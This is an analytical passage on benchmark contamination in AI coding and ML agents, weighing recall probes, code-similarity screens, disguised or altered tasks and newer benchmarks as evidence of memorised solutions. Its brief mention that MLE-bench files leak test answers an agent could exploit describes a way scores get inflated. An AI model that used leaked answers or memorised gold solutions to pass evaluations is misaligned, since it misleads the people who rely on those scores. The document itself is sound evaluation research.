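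The file list makes the result more ambiguous. With the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file for 87 per cent of the January 2025 issues, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The list added 52 points on the January issues, so the model could evidently recognise the right file and had mostly lacked the exact path. It added only 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the model seems to have known the paths already. A model that had memorised the layout of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects, but none of the issues, would produce the same pattern.

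Liang and colleagues' results on newer issues suggest that models remember the particular issues in SWE-bench Verified, because knowing the repository's layout should have helped with the newer issues too. Giving models a current file list for the newer issues could settle the question. If the gap to SWE-bench Verified closed, the models had probably been relying on an outdated memory of the layout. If the gap remained, memory of the particular issues would be the better explanation.

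Models can also reason their way to answers that an evaluator meant to be out of reach. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, with no tools and with extended reasoning turned off. It answered 24.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 86.9 per cent when it could search the web. In some transcripts, which ran to more than 5,000 tokens, the model worked through possible answers from general knowledge. Among the shorter transcripts, 15.1 per cent of the answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorisation. The correction is sensible, but the figure is not strictly an upper bound, because the model may have failed to produce some answers it had memorised.

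### From the file to the fix

A model may remember which file to change without remembering the change itself. Liang and colleagues tested whether models remembered the change with two more tasks. In the first, they removed the functions that needed fixing and asked the model to write them, given only the functions' names, the issue and the rest of the file. Claude 4 Opus's versions shared about twice as much exact wording with the gold patch on SWE-bench Verified as on newer issues from the same projects. In the second, they showed the model only the lines of code before a change and asked it to continue. It matched at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 per cent of the tasks.

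The second result is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues did not repeat that test on newer code. Some changed passages may be only a line or two long, so two competent programmers could write them identically. The rate rose with each generation of Claude, from 12.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could mean that later models have memorised more or that they are better at predicting code. Newer models still show signs of verbatim copying. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the models with the strongest signs in *E2E-SWE* (2026), where agents build whole projects from a specification.

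The most direct attempt to extract gold patches is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the gold patch and the tests, and 15 turns to get the model being questioned to reveal details that model had not been given. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer and could write the opening words of the model's reply, which makes the model more likely to continue from them. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might have revealed it in its prompts, a second judge checked the worst cases for leaks.

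OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. It published one example for each of the three models, and some are more convincing than others.

Gemini's answer is the clearest example. GPT-5 gave it only the identifier of a Django task and asked for the description and the patch. Gemini correctly replied that Django's username check accepted names ending in a line break, and it gave the corrected pattern for both affected classes. It could not have worked this out from the prompt.

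GPT-5.2 received the identifier of another Django task and part of a sentence from the issue, about avoiding a database query when there is no username. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the developers had added, which stop the login early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the step that looks for the username under another label, such as an email address, rather than after it. Its version would therefore wrongly refuse some logins. An agent with this partial recall could run Django's tests, see the failure and move the two lines.

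Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix deleted these lines, but they were in Astropy's public code before anyone fixed the issue, and the prompt already included the issue's aim, which was to stop the conversion those lines carried out. A model that had memorised the old version of Astropy and never seen the fix could have given the same answer.

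OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, so its examples prove that models have memorised some of the fixes but not how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, starting with the most general. After each piece, they checked whether the model's answer contained task-specific details that the prompt had not yet mentioned. For every model, they found such details on more than 65 per cent of the tasks. On more than 18 per cent, the model recalled part of the actual patch or tests.

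The 18 per cent figure is more informative than the 65 per cent. The 65 per cent includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or function, and Liang and colleagues' models could name the right file for about half of the issues even in projects outside the benchmark. The 18 per cent is harder to explain by guessing, although some fixes are so short or conventional that a good programmer would write the same lines. Chen and colleagues did not run the probe on issues too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the experts mistake a good guess for a memorised answer.

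### Whether a model uses what it remembers

Even a perfect probe would only establish that a model can produce a solution when pressed. In an ordinary run, nobody gives the agent a task identifier or tells it to quote from memory, but the agent does see the surrounding code, which may prompt it to recall a fix that a bare question would not. A model could therefore recall patches in a probe more or less often than it relies on them in its work.

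OpenAI's evidence that exposure raises scores comes mainly from its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called edit_only, which was not explicitly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. A solver without this knowledge would almost certainly have failed. But the recalled fact concerned a later version of Django, which OpenAI traces to the release notes, and GPT-5.2 still had to write the code itself. OpenAI also did not compare success rates on tasks that a model had and had not seen, which would have shown how much exposure adds to the overall score.

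Mythos Preview's score suggests that the problem is not limited to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and judged 82 of them (59.4 per cent) extremely difficult or impossible because of faults in the tests or descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, which means it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed at least 50 of those 82. Either it had memorised details that the tests required, or the engineers underestimated how often a strong model can guess them.

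Anthropic accepts part of this. It found signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and says its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. It denies that memorisation explains the model's improvement over earlier versions of Claude, because the improvement remained after it removed suspected tasks and also appeared on private benchmarks. OpenAI went further and stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for now, because its probe found fewer and milder cases there and no model produced a complete gold patch. Anthropic still reports SWE-bench scores but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a separate coding benchmark, it left suspected tasks out of the headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

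Recalling something about a task is often not enough to solve it. Chen and colleagues found signs of recall for GPT-5.4-mini on more than 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it solved only 46.8 per cent of them as an agent. So on at least 18 per cent of the tasks, the model showed signs of recalling something specific and still failed.

A model that remembers a task's solution can still solve the task without it. In one run that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview worked out a fix, built it and tested it. It seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end, and then submitted a version with exactly the same helper functions as the patch. A recall probe would have correctly identified this task as memorised, but it could not have shown that the model had already produced its own solution.

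## Comparing the agent's work with known solutions

A recall probe tests what a model can produce when asked. To find out whether remembered code ended up in an agent's work, an evaluator can compare the agent's program with published solutions, much as universities check student programs for plagiarism. This requires a measure of similarity and an estimate of how similar independently written programs would be.

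### Measuring similarity

Plagiarism tools usually split two programs into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets, and look for short sequences of tokens that occur in both. This can find a copy in which one line has changed, which a search for identical files would miss. Many tools also treat all variable names as the same token, so renaming variables doesn't hide a copy.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of short token sequences in two files. Two common measures are

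$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in either file. Containment divides the same number by the sequences in the smaller file only. In the bat competition, suppose an agent's file has 400 sequences, all copied from a winner's 20,000-sequence notebook. Suppose also that two other notebooks of 20,000 sequences each were written independently but share 2,000 sequences of routine code, such as the lines that load the recordings.

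| | Shared sequences | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short file copied whole from a long notebook | 400 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two long notebooks written separately | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Overlap is near zero for the copied file, lower than for the separate notebooks, because most of the winner's notebook isn't in the agent's file. Containment correctly scores the copied file higher than the separate notebooks. But a very short file that only imports libraries and reads a table will be almost wholly contained in thousands of unrelated notebooks. Evaluators can reduce such false alarms by also measuring the longest unbroken match, since routine code tends to match in short pieces.

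Embeddings are less sensitive to wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Embeddings can therefore match two functions that do the same thing in different code. But any two programs for the same task tend to have similar embeddings, even if neither was copied from the other.

### Malena's code and 1,350 Kaggle solutions

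Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, checked whether an agent called Malena had copied code from Kaggle notebooks. They measured containment rather than overlap because Malena's files are usually much shorter than the notebooks, and they also used the longest match and embeddings. They mainly wanted to find out whether elaborate harnesses help a strong model, and they built Malena as a minimal alternative. The model has one session of up to 24 hours to read files, run code and register as many submissions as it likes. It gets no score on the hidden test data, so it has to estimate its accuracy from the labelled data.

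Malena was tested on 30 of the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. With the open model GLM 5.2, it earned a medal 62.5 per cent of the time.

To check for copying, Brilliantov and colleagues collected 1,350 human solutions to the 30 competitions and compared each one with every snapshot of Malena's code. This made 924,750 pairs, which implies 685 snapshots. For each pair they measured containment and the longest match with Dolos, the similarity tool that MLE-bench uses. They took the same measurements for 473,850 pairs of human solutions and used the 95th percentile of each as a threshold. A pair counted as suspicious only if it exceeded both thresholds, and none of the 924,750 pairs did.

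The embedding check split each program into chunks and compared only programs for the same competition. It covered 62,207 pairs of a Malena snapshot and a human solution, and 33,465 pairs of human solutions. One score compares the average embedding of each program. Another, Chamfer similarity, matches each chunk with the most similar chunk in the other program, averages these similarities, and then averages the results for the two directions.

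| | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, human and human | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Containment, Malena and human | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Average embedding, human and human | 0.735 | 0.877 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Average embedding, Malena and human | 0.773 | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Chamfer, human and human | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
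| Chamfer, Malena and human | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

On both embedding scores, Malena's solutions are typically about as similar to human solutions as human solutions are to each other, or slightly more so. At the 95th and 99th percentiles, where copies should appear, Malena's solutions are less similar to human solutions than human solutions are to each other. Brilliantov and colleagues also report the Chamfer scores after subtracting 0.504, the typical score for programs from different competitions. This adds no evidence, because subtracting the same number from both groups doesn't change the difference between them.

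### Pooling different competitions

The containment check pools all 30 competitions, so most of its pairs compare programs written for different tasks, such as identifying whales and predicting taxi fares. Judging by the number of pairs in the embedding check, only about 7 per cent of the pairs come from the same competition. Brilliantov and colleagues say they will explain why they pooled the competitions, but they don't.

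Pooling makes the containment percentiles nearly useless as evidence of copying. If each of the 685 snapshots were a complete copy of one human solution, only one pair in 1,350 would be a copy, and the 99th percentile would hardly move. Copying also can't explain much of the gap between the medians, because nearly all the pairs combine work from different competitions. The gap probably reflects differences in style or format, such as short scripts compared with long notebooks.

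The absence of suspicious pairs is much better evidence, because a single clear copy would have produced one. Pooling probably made this test stricter. Programs for different competitions have little in common, so including them lowers the thresholds, and less blatant copies can exceed them. I therefore think wholesale copying from these 1,350 solutions is unlikely.

The human baseline probably includes some copied work, though. Kaggle users can copy and edit each other's public notebooks, and human pairs at the 99th percentile share 45 per cent of the smaller file. Such copying would raise the thresholds. A containment threshold of 0.143 also lets an agent copy up to a seventh of a file without being flagged, and that seventh could include the one function that matters.

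To measure how well the check catches a copy that a model has edited, an evaluator could have a model rewrite some of the 1,350 solutions in its own style and count how many the check flags. Brilliantov and colleagues report no such test.

The embedding results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each snapshot is compared with about 90 human solutions from its own competition. If half the snapshots were each copied from one of these solutions, copies would make up about half a per cent of the pairs, too few to show at the 99th percentile. Copying would be easier to see if many people had also imitated the copied notebook, because each copy would then match several solutions.

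Chamfer similarity can also understate copying when a file is short. If Malena copied a short file whole from a long notebook, the similarity would be 1 from the file to the notebook, but only about 0.5 from the notebook to the file if the rest of the notebook were unrelated. The average would be about 0.75, which is below the 95th percentile for human pairs.

### Similar patches without copying

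A close match between an agent's short fix and the known one doesn't prove copying, because competent programmers can independently write the same short fix. Longer solutions leave more room for differences. The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, and they need changes more than 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. The reference solutions, or gold patches, are in the projects' public histories, so models may have trained on them. *SWE Atlas* therefore compares every passing solution with its gold patch by measuring the overlap between their sets of added lines. The average overlap was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the benchmark's test-writing tasks, the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were only 0.08 to 0.11.

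The designers conclude that passing refactoring solutions share a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch, and that the agents wrote the rest independently. This understates the similarity, because the overlap score divides the shared lines by all the distinct lines in both patches. Two patches that each add 100 lines and share 68 contain 132 distinct lines, so their overlap is 68/132, or about 0.52. If the patches are of similar length, then Opus 4.6 shared about two thirds of its added lines with the gold patch and GPT-5.4 about half.

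The designers also say that the distribution of scores doesn't fit verbatim memorisation, but they publish only averages. An average of 0.51 could mean that every solution overlaps with the gold patch by about half, or that half the solutions are exact copies and the others have almost nothing in common with it.

Much of the similarity could arise without memorisation. Refactoring consists largely of moving existing code, so the agent and the original developers would both add lines that were already in the repository. Also, 64 per cent of the tasks specify the interface the new code must have. Test-writing tasks ask for new code, which probably explains why the overlap is so much lower there. This low overlap is good evidence against widespread verbatim recall of the tests. The refactoring figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the code of two human engineers would overlap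 on the same tasks, and *SWE Atlas* has no such baseline.

### Anthropic's screen

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a Claude-based auditor that compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorisation. The auditor looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic instructed it to discount similarities that any competent solver would produce.

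A separate rule flags patches that repeat a lot of the gold patch's comments word for word. Comments are useful evidence because they don't affect whether the code works, so a programmer who has never seen the fix could word them in many ways.

Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two earlier Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. If any model's attempt at a task looked memorised, Anthropic removed that task for all three models. At its reference threshold, a memorisation probability of 0.7, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the tasks in each benchmark.

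Removing the suspected tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Most of the lead remained, since on the full benchmarks it had been 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. It also remained substantial at other thresholds. Mythos Preview's headline scores still include the suspected tasks.

When Anthropic loosened the filter and let suspected tasks back in, the earlier models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly stable. The suspected tasks were therefore harder than average for the earlier models but not for Mythos Preview. Memorisation could explain this, as Anthropic acknowledges. Another possibility is that harder tasks need longer fixes, which give the auditor more chances to find a distinctive match.

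The screen is better evidence about the gap between the models' scores than about the scores themselves. If all three models had memorised fixes without the auditor detecting it, every score could be too high while the gap stayed about right. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but does not report how often they are wrong. It could estimate the auditor's false-alarm rate by running it on tasks newer than the models, since the models could not have memorised those fixes.

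### Copied ideas

An agent can reuse an idea without reusing any code. Its program may share almost no token sequences with the winning program even if it follows a remembered method, such as turning each bat recording into an image.

One likely example from Malena's runs is pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels the test data with its own predictions and then trains on those labels. Brilliantov and colleagues describe it as a technique from the Kaggle community. In a competition to grade eye disease from photographs, Malena used a version of it both with GLM 5.2 and with another open model, Kimi K3.

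Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery because the two runs shared nothing, but both models' training data may have described the technique. The paper also counts the technique as rare because 90 per cent of the agent runs on that task did not use it. But this compares Malena only with other agents, and the technique could be common among the human solutions.

In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, Malena's first snapshot already included the main plan: compute an embedding for each photograph, find the most similar known whales, and report a new whale if none was close enough. Malena settled on the architecture within its first 17 snapshots and spent the other 63 improving the parts. Comparing code can't show whether the plan came from a write-up of that competition or from general knowledge of image search.

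In the same paper, Brilliantov and colleagues had GLM 5.2 describe the techniques in each snapshot without task-specific details, then grouped descriptions of the same technique to compare agents with each other. Applying this method to the 1,350 human solutions could show whether Malena's combination of techniques was unusually close to one person's. A close match would be suspicious if the combination were uncommon, but not if it were standard.

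### Sources outside the collection

A comparison can detect copying only from solutions in the collection. The 1,350 solutions average 45 per competition, while a popular Kaggle competition attracts thousands of teams. Many competitors also describe their methods in forum posts, and a code comparison would not detect a method taken from a post.

An agent can also take the answers from the task's files. In three of the 30 competitions, MLE-bench's original files include the test answers or data that reveal them, such as the outlines of the kidney structures the agent is supposed to find. An agent that used these files could score very well with code unlike any published solution. Brilliantov and colleagues removed the leaks before they compared Malena with other harnesses.

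Malena was also tested on NatureBench, in which agents try to beat the published results of scientific papers. NatureBench was chosen partly because it has no public collection of solutions to memorise. But each task is based on a paper that reports a successful method, so a model may still know the main idea.

Some benchmarks have no reference solution. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) ask agents to add features to a software library and grade them by running tests. They argue that this reduces the incentive to memorise one particular solution, because any adequate solution can pass. But a memorised solution can also pass, and the evaluator has no reference solution to compare it with. Yan and Kjolstad acknowledge that successful patches could enter future training data.

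The most complete collection of solutions to compare against is the model's training data, which usually only the developer can search. Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and found the text of most of the questions and their answers. A search like this can show that a model could have memorised an answer, but not that it did or that it relied on the answer during the test.

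## Changing the task so that a remembered solution no longer fits

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data can still change the task and see whether the agent's score changes. This doesn't require a collection of known solutions, and it can detect remembered ideas as well as remembered code.

An evaluator can disguise a known task. In the bat competition, the evaluator could remove the competition's name and rename its files. This would make the agent less likely to recognise the task, though the old solution would still work. The evaluator can also alter the task so that the old solution fails. Suppose the winning program discards all sound below 15 kilohertz. If the evaluator slows every recording down tenfold, a call at 40 kilohertz drops to 4 kilohertz, and the remembered program discards it. A third option is to use a competition that opened after the model's training data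 ended.

| Change | If the agent relies on a remembered solution | If the agent works the solution out |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the task | The score falls, provided the disguise works | The score holds, unless the disguise adds work |
| Alter the task | The score falls, and the errors match the old solution | The score holds, if the new version is no harder |
| Use a newer task | The score is lower than on similar older tasks | The score is about the same as on similar older tasks |

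The conditions in the table cause most of the difficulty in interpreting scores. A lower score can mean that the agent could no longer use a remembered solution or that the changed task is harder, and evaluators need a control to distinguish between these explanations.

### MLE-bench's tests in 2024

OpenAI ran two early tests of this kind for *MLE-bench*. The first left the tasks unchanged and checked whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it was more familiar with. For each competition, the researchers took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically written by winners to explain their approach. They measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of this text, given the preceding tokens. Familiarity had no positive relationship with the agent's score.

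This is weak evidence against recall, because competitions differ in more than familiarity. A famous competition might also be difficult, which would hide any benefit from having read about it. The measure also depends partly on how predictable the writing is.

For the second test, the researchers rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand, removing each competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any inessential text. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.4 per cent of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5 per cent with the originals. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the test could have missed a true drop of about 2 points, or roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

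*MLE-bench* does not guarantee that its null result for GPT-4o holds for later models. The best agent in 2024, which used o1-preview, earned medals in 16.9 per cent of competitions. Malena with GLM 5.2 has since reached a medal rate of 62.5 per cent on 30 of them. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence about how a model with that medal rate solves the tasks.

### Disguising a whole repository

Rewriting the description also leaves the rest of the task recognisable. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by disguising SWE-bench Verified in four ways, separately and together. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did.

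With renaming, Django's class QuerySet might appear to the agent as LedgerSuite, and other names containing "Query" would contain "Ledger" instead. When the agent runs a command, the harness translates the names back so that the command acts on the real project. Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. Human reviewers also compared 100 disguised tasks of each kind with the originals.

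| | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | | | | | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points, which suggests that a test like the one in *MLE-bench* could easily miss a model's reliance on familiar material.

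Renaming caused the largest drop in performance, but some of that drop could come from the new names being less helpful. A programmer who doesn't know Django can guess that a QuerySet is a set of queries, but the name LedgerSuite gives no similar clue.

Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. If the disguise simply made tasks harder, it should have lowered the score on these too. The effect of familiarity is then the difference between two drops:

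$$(K_{\text{original}} - K_{\text{disguised}}) - (N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{disguised}})$$

Here $K$ is the score on tasks the model may know and $N$ is the score on new ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27 per cent of the new tasks with and without the disguise, so the second drop is zero and the estimate is the full 11.2 points.

That estimate is uncertain because 17.27 per cent of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise removed about a quarter of GPT-5.4-mini's successes. A quarter of 19 is four or five tasks, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss of that size.

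The number of actions is more convincing. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76 per cent more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8 per cent more on the new tasks. Most of the extra actions on SWE-bench Verified were searches and reads rather than edits. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. It evidently could no longer go straight to the relevant code, but it could still find the fix.

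The model may have remembered the fixes, or it may just have known Django well, as many human programmers do. The disguise also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 on SWE-QA, which asks questions about a repository and has no patch to remember. This suggests that the model had been relying on knowledge of the project, or that the new names were less helpful. Disguising new issues from the same 12 old projects would help to separate the explanations, since a model could know those projects but not those fixes. Liang and colleagues used such issues for their file-naming probe, but Chen and colleagues took their control from a different benchmark with different projects.

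### When the change makes the task harder

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed SWE-bench Verified in ways that would make the tasks harder for anyone. It replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files, moved constants out of the code into separate data files, renamed the file with the bug, and put nearly identical fake files next to it. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8 to 49.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 75.2 to 63.2 per cent, and GPT-4.1 from 38.4 to 18.2.

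This 17-point average drop is larger than most of those in Chen and colleagues' study, but it is weaker evidence of recall. Li and colleagues conclude that it happens because agents are bad at tracing relationships between files, not because they rely on recall, and another of their results supports this. In one set of new tasks, the agent had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5's success rate rose from 11 to 82 per cent when it also got a summary of how the repository had changed.

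Recall may still have contributed to the original scores. GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. It may have recalled where the bug was, or the issue may have made the location obvious. Running the same rearrangement on issues that can't have been in the model's training data would show how much of the 17-point drop comes from the rearranged tasks being harder.

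An evaluator could also give the original and disguised tasks to a control group of programmers who have never used the project. If the disguise slowed them as much as it slowed the agent, there would be little reason to attribute the agent's slowdown to a memorised solution that no longer fits.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

Altering a task has an advantage over disguising it, because the agent's mistakes can reveal their source. In a simple example from outside agent research, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested language models on arithmetic problems with a new rule that addition comes before multiplication. Under this rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. A model that answers 14 has probably ignored the new rule and used the one it learned.

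Across all the altered problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent on a set of ordinary problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0 per cent, compared with 64.2. The researchers conclude that models recite instead of reasoning. The scores alone don't establish that, since people also make mistakes when they have to suppress a habit, but answers that match the old rule are good evidence for it. These were small models, and the order of operations is general knowledge rather than the leaked solution to a test.

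*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to code. The researchers rename 5, 10 or all 19 of a set of names in a software library and give the agent the new ones. For each name, they record whether the agent wrote the new name, the old name, a mixture of both, or a name from neither set. The pass rate would not help here, because a program with several wrong names often doesn't run. Old names suggest that the agent relied on memory, while invented names are a different kind of failure.

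In the slowed-down bat task, the 15-kilohertz filter would serve the same purpose as the old name. An agent that had examined the recordings would have no reason to include the filter, so finding it in the first submission would be strong evidence of recall. But the agent might then score badly, notice that the filter deletes every call, and remove it. If the rest of the remembered program still worked, the final score could be excellent. A good score on an altered task therefore shows only that the agent can adapt a solution, not that it can produce one.

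### Tasks newer than the model

A solution written after training ended can't be in the training data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a benchmark of recent GitHub issues for this reason. The best agent at the time solved 19.25 per cent of them, far below agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The designers thought this might be a sign of overfitting to the older benchmark, but the two sets of issues may also differ in difficulty.

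A more informative comparison is within the new benchmark, where the best agent solved 22.96 per cent of issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89 per cent of those from other projects, even though the other projects are generally smaller and simpler. Since all the issues were new, the gap suggests some benefit from knowing the project itself, though it is only about 4 points.

The benchmark needs a constant supply of new issues, because issues from early 2025 could be in the training data of any model built in 2026. As a result, scores from different years come from different tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows what happens without new tasks. Its designers repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks and stopped agents from looking up solutions during the test. Frontier systems now solve almost every task, but the public fixes are older than the models, and the designers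 acknowledge that they can't prevent memorisation in training. The near-perfect scores could therefore come from very capable agents or from agents that remember many of the fixes.

A new task can have an old solution. Two projects may have the same bug years apart, and Spiesberger and colleagues found earlier problems that matched in meaning, rather than wording, for most of the contest problems they checked. A task's recent date therefore rules out little beyond verbatim recall of its own solution.

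### RExBench

Evaluators can also write a new task and keep the solution private. For *RExBench*, Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 12 published AI papers and asked agents to carry out a new experiment that builds on each paper's code. For example, one paper's original experiment tests whether models can learn invented words from definitions, and the extension tests what happens when the words already exist and have another meaning.

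An expert implemented each extension first, which proves that it can be done. The agent passes if its code produces the same numbers as the expert's or, where results vary between runs, numbers within two standard deviations of the expert's average. Edwards and colleagues keep the solutions in private repositories and avoided GitHub because developers have trained models on its data.

The best agent in the original tests used Claude 4 Sonnet and succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 42 per cent, or 62 per cent with hints from the experts. Both used OpenHands, a harness that lets the model take many steps. Newer models would probably do better.

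The safeguards are weaker for two of the 12 tasks, because their ideas come from other published papers. The code for those ideas is either private or written separately from the original project. The detailed results allow a comparison that Edwards and colleagues don't make:

| Model, in OpenHands without hints | All 12 tasks | The two with published ideas | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 90% | 14% |
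| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 30% |

The two tasks may be easy, which could explain the result without recall. One of them only asks the agent to retrain a model without stopping early, and Edwards and colleagues found that agents did worse on extensions that needed more lines of code. They found no meaningful link between success and the paper's citation count, and only a negligible link between success and the popularity of its code. All of these comparisons are weak evidence because there were only 12 tasks.

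RExBench also has a serious limitation as a test of iteration. Edwards and colleagues didn't let the agents run Python code, so an agent could read files and revise its work but couldn't see whether its experiment ran. The low scores are evidence that agents struggled to write unfamiliar research code without running it, but they provide very little evidence about what the same agents could have done with feedback.

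### ResearchGym

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, do let agents run experiments. They took five papers that won distinctions at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods it improved on. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each original method back and checked that it still produced roughly the published scores, so a solution exists.

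To keep the agent from finding that solution, they limited web search to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers. They also chose papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended. This is uncertain because three of the five come from ICLR, which makes submissions public months before the conference.

GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs. The task in that run was to explain the predictions of time-series models. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, above the published method's 0.463, but stayed below the older method on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two commercial agents. Averaged over the five tasks, with a missing result counted as zero, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex reached 62 per cent of the published scores and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 24 per cent.

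In a further test, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent the main idea of the missing method, without code or settings, which is close to giving it a partial memory of the solution. The agent still didn't beat the older method on any of the five tasks. On one task, it described the idea correctly but then trained on an empty set of generated data without noticing. Remembering a paper's idea may therefore be of little use to models of that generation if they can't carry it out, but a more capable agent could benefit much more.

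The agents' own ideas were not as new as their names made them sound. On one task, in which a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, more than 20 runs produced methods with names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. All of them used the same two well-known techniques, training a small set of added weights and penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier categories. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the older methods in the supplied code often influenced the agents' choice.

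Here the agent is recalling a recipe, and a new task can't prevent that. This would be fine on many tasks, but ResearchGym requires a new method, so 20 versions of one familiar idea are a poor result even if one of them scores well.

### Generating fresh tasks

Writing new tasks by hand is slow, and the tasks become public or go out of date. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses templates instead. One template places particles on a square grid, then moves and rotates them, and the task is to find where they end up. A program picks the details, works out the correct answer and can produce as many versions as the evaluator wants. Settings such as the grid size and the number of moves control the difficulty.

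In their system, one language model adjusts these settings until another model solves a target share of the tasks. With GPT-5 choosing the settings and o4-mini attempting the tasks, o4-mini's solve rate missed the target by an average of 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the template. These scores don't measure o4-mini's ability, because GPT-5 chose the settings to reach the target.

Templates could, however, provide a matched control, which is hard to find in most of the other studies. An evaluator could publish 500 tasks generated from one template and later generate 500 more with the same settings. The two sets would be equally hard, apart from chance differences. If a new model did much better on the published set, it had probably seen those tasks before.

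Equal scores would rule out only memory of particular answers. The same method solves every version of the grid task, so a model that has practised on thousands of grids can apply it to a new one. The evaluator would have to change the rules as well as the numbers to test whether the model can work out a method for itself.

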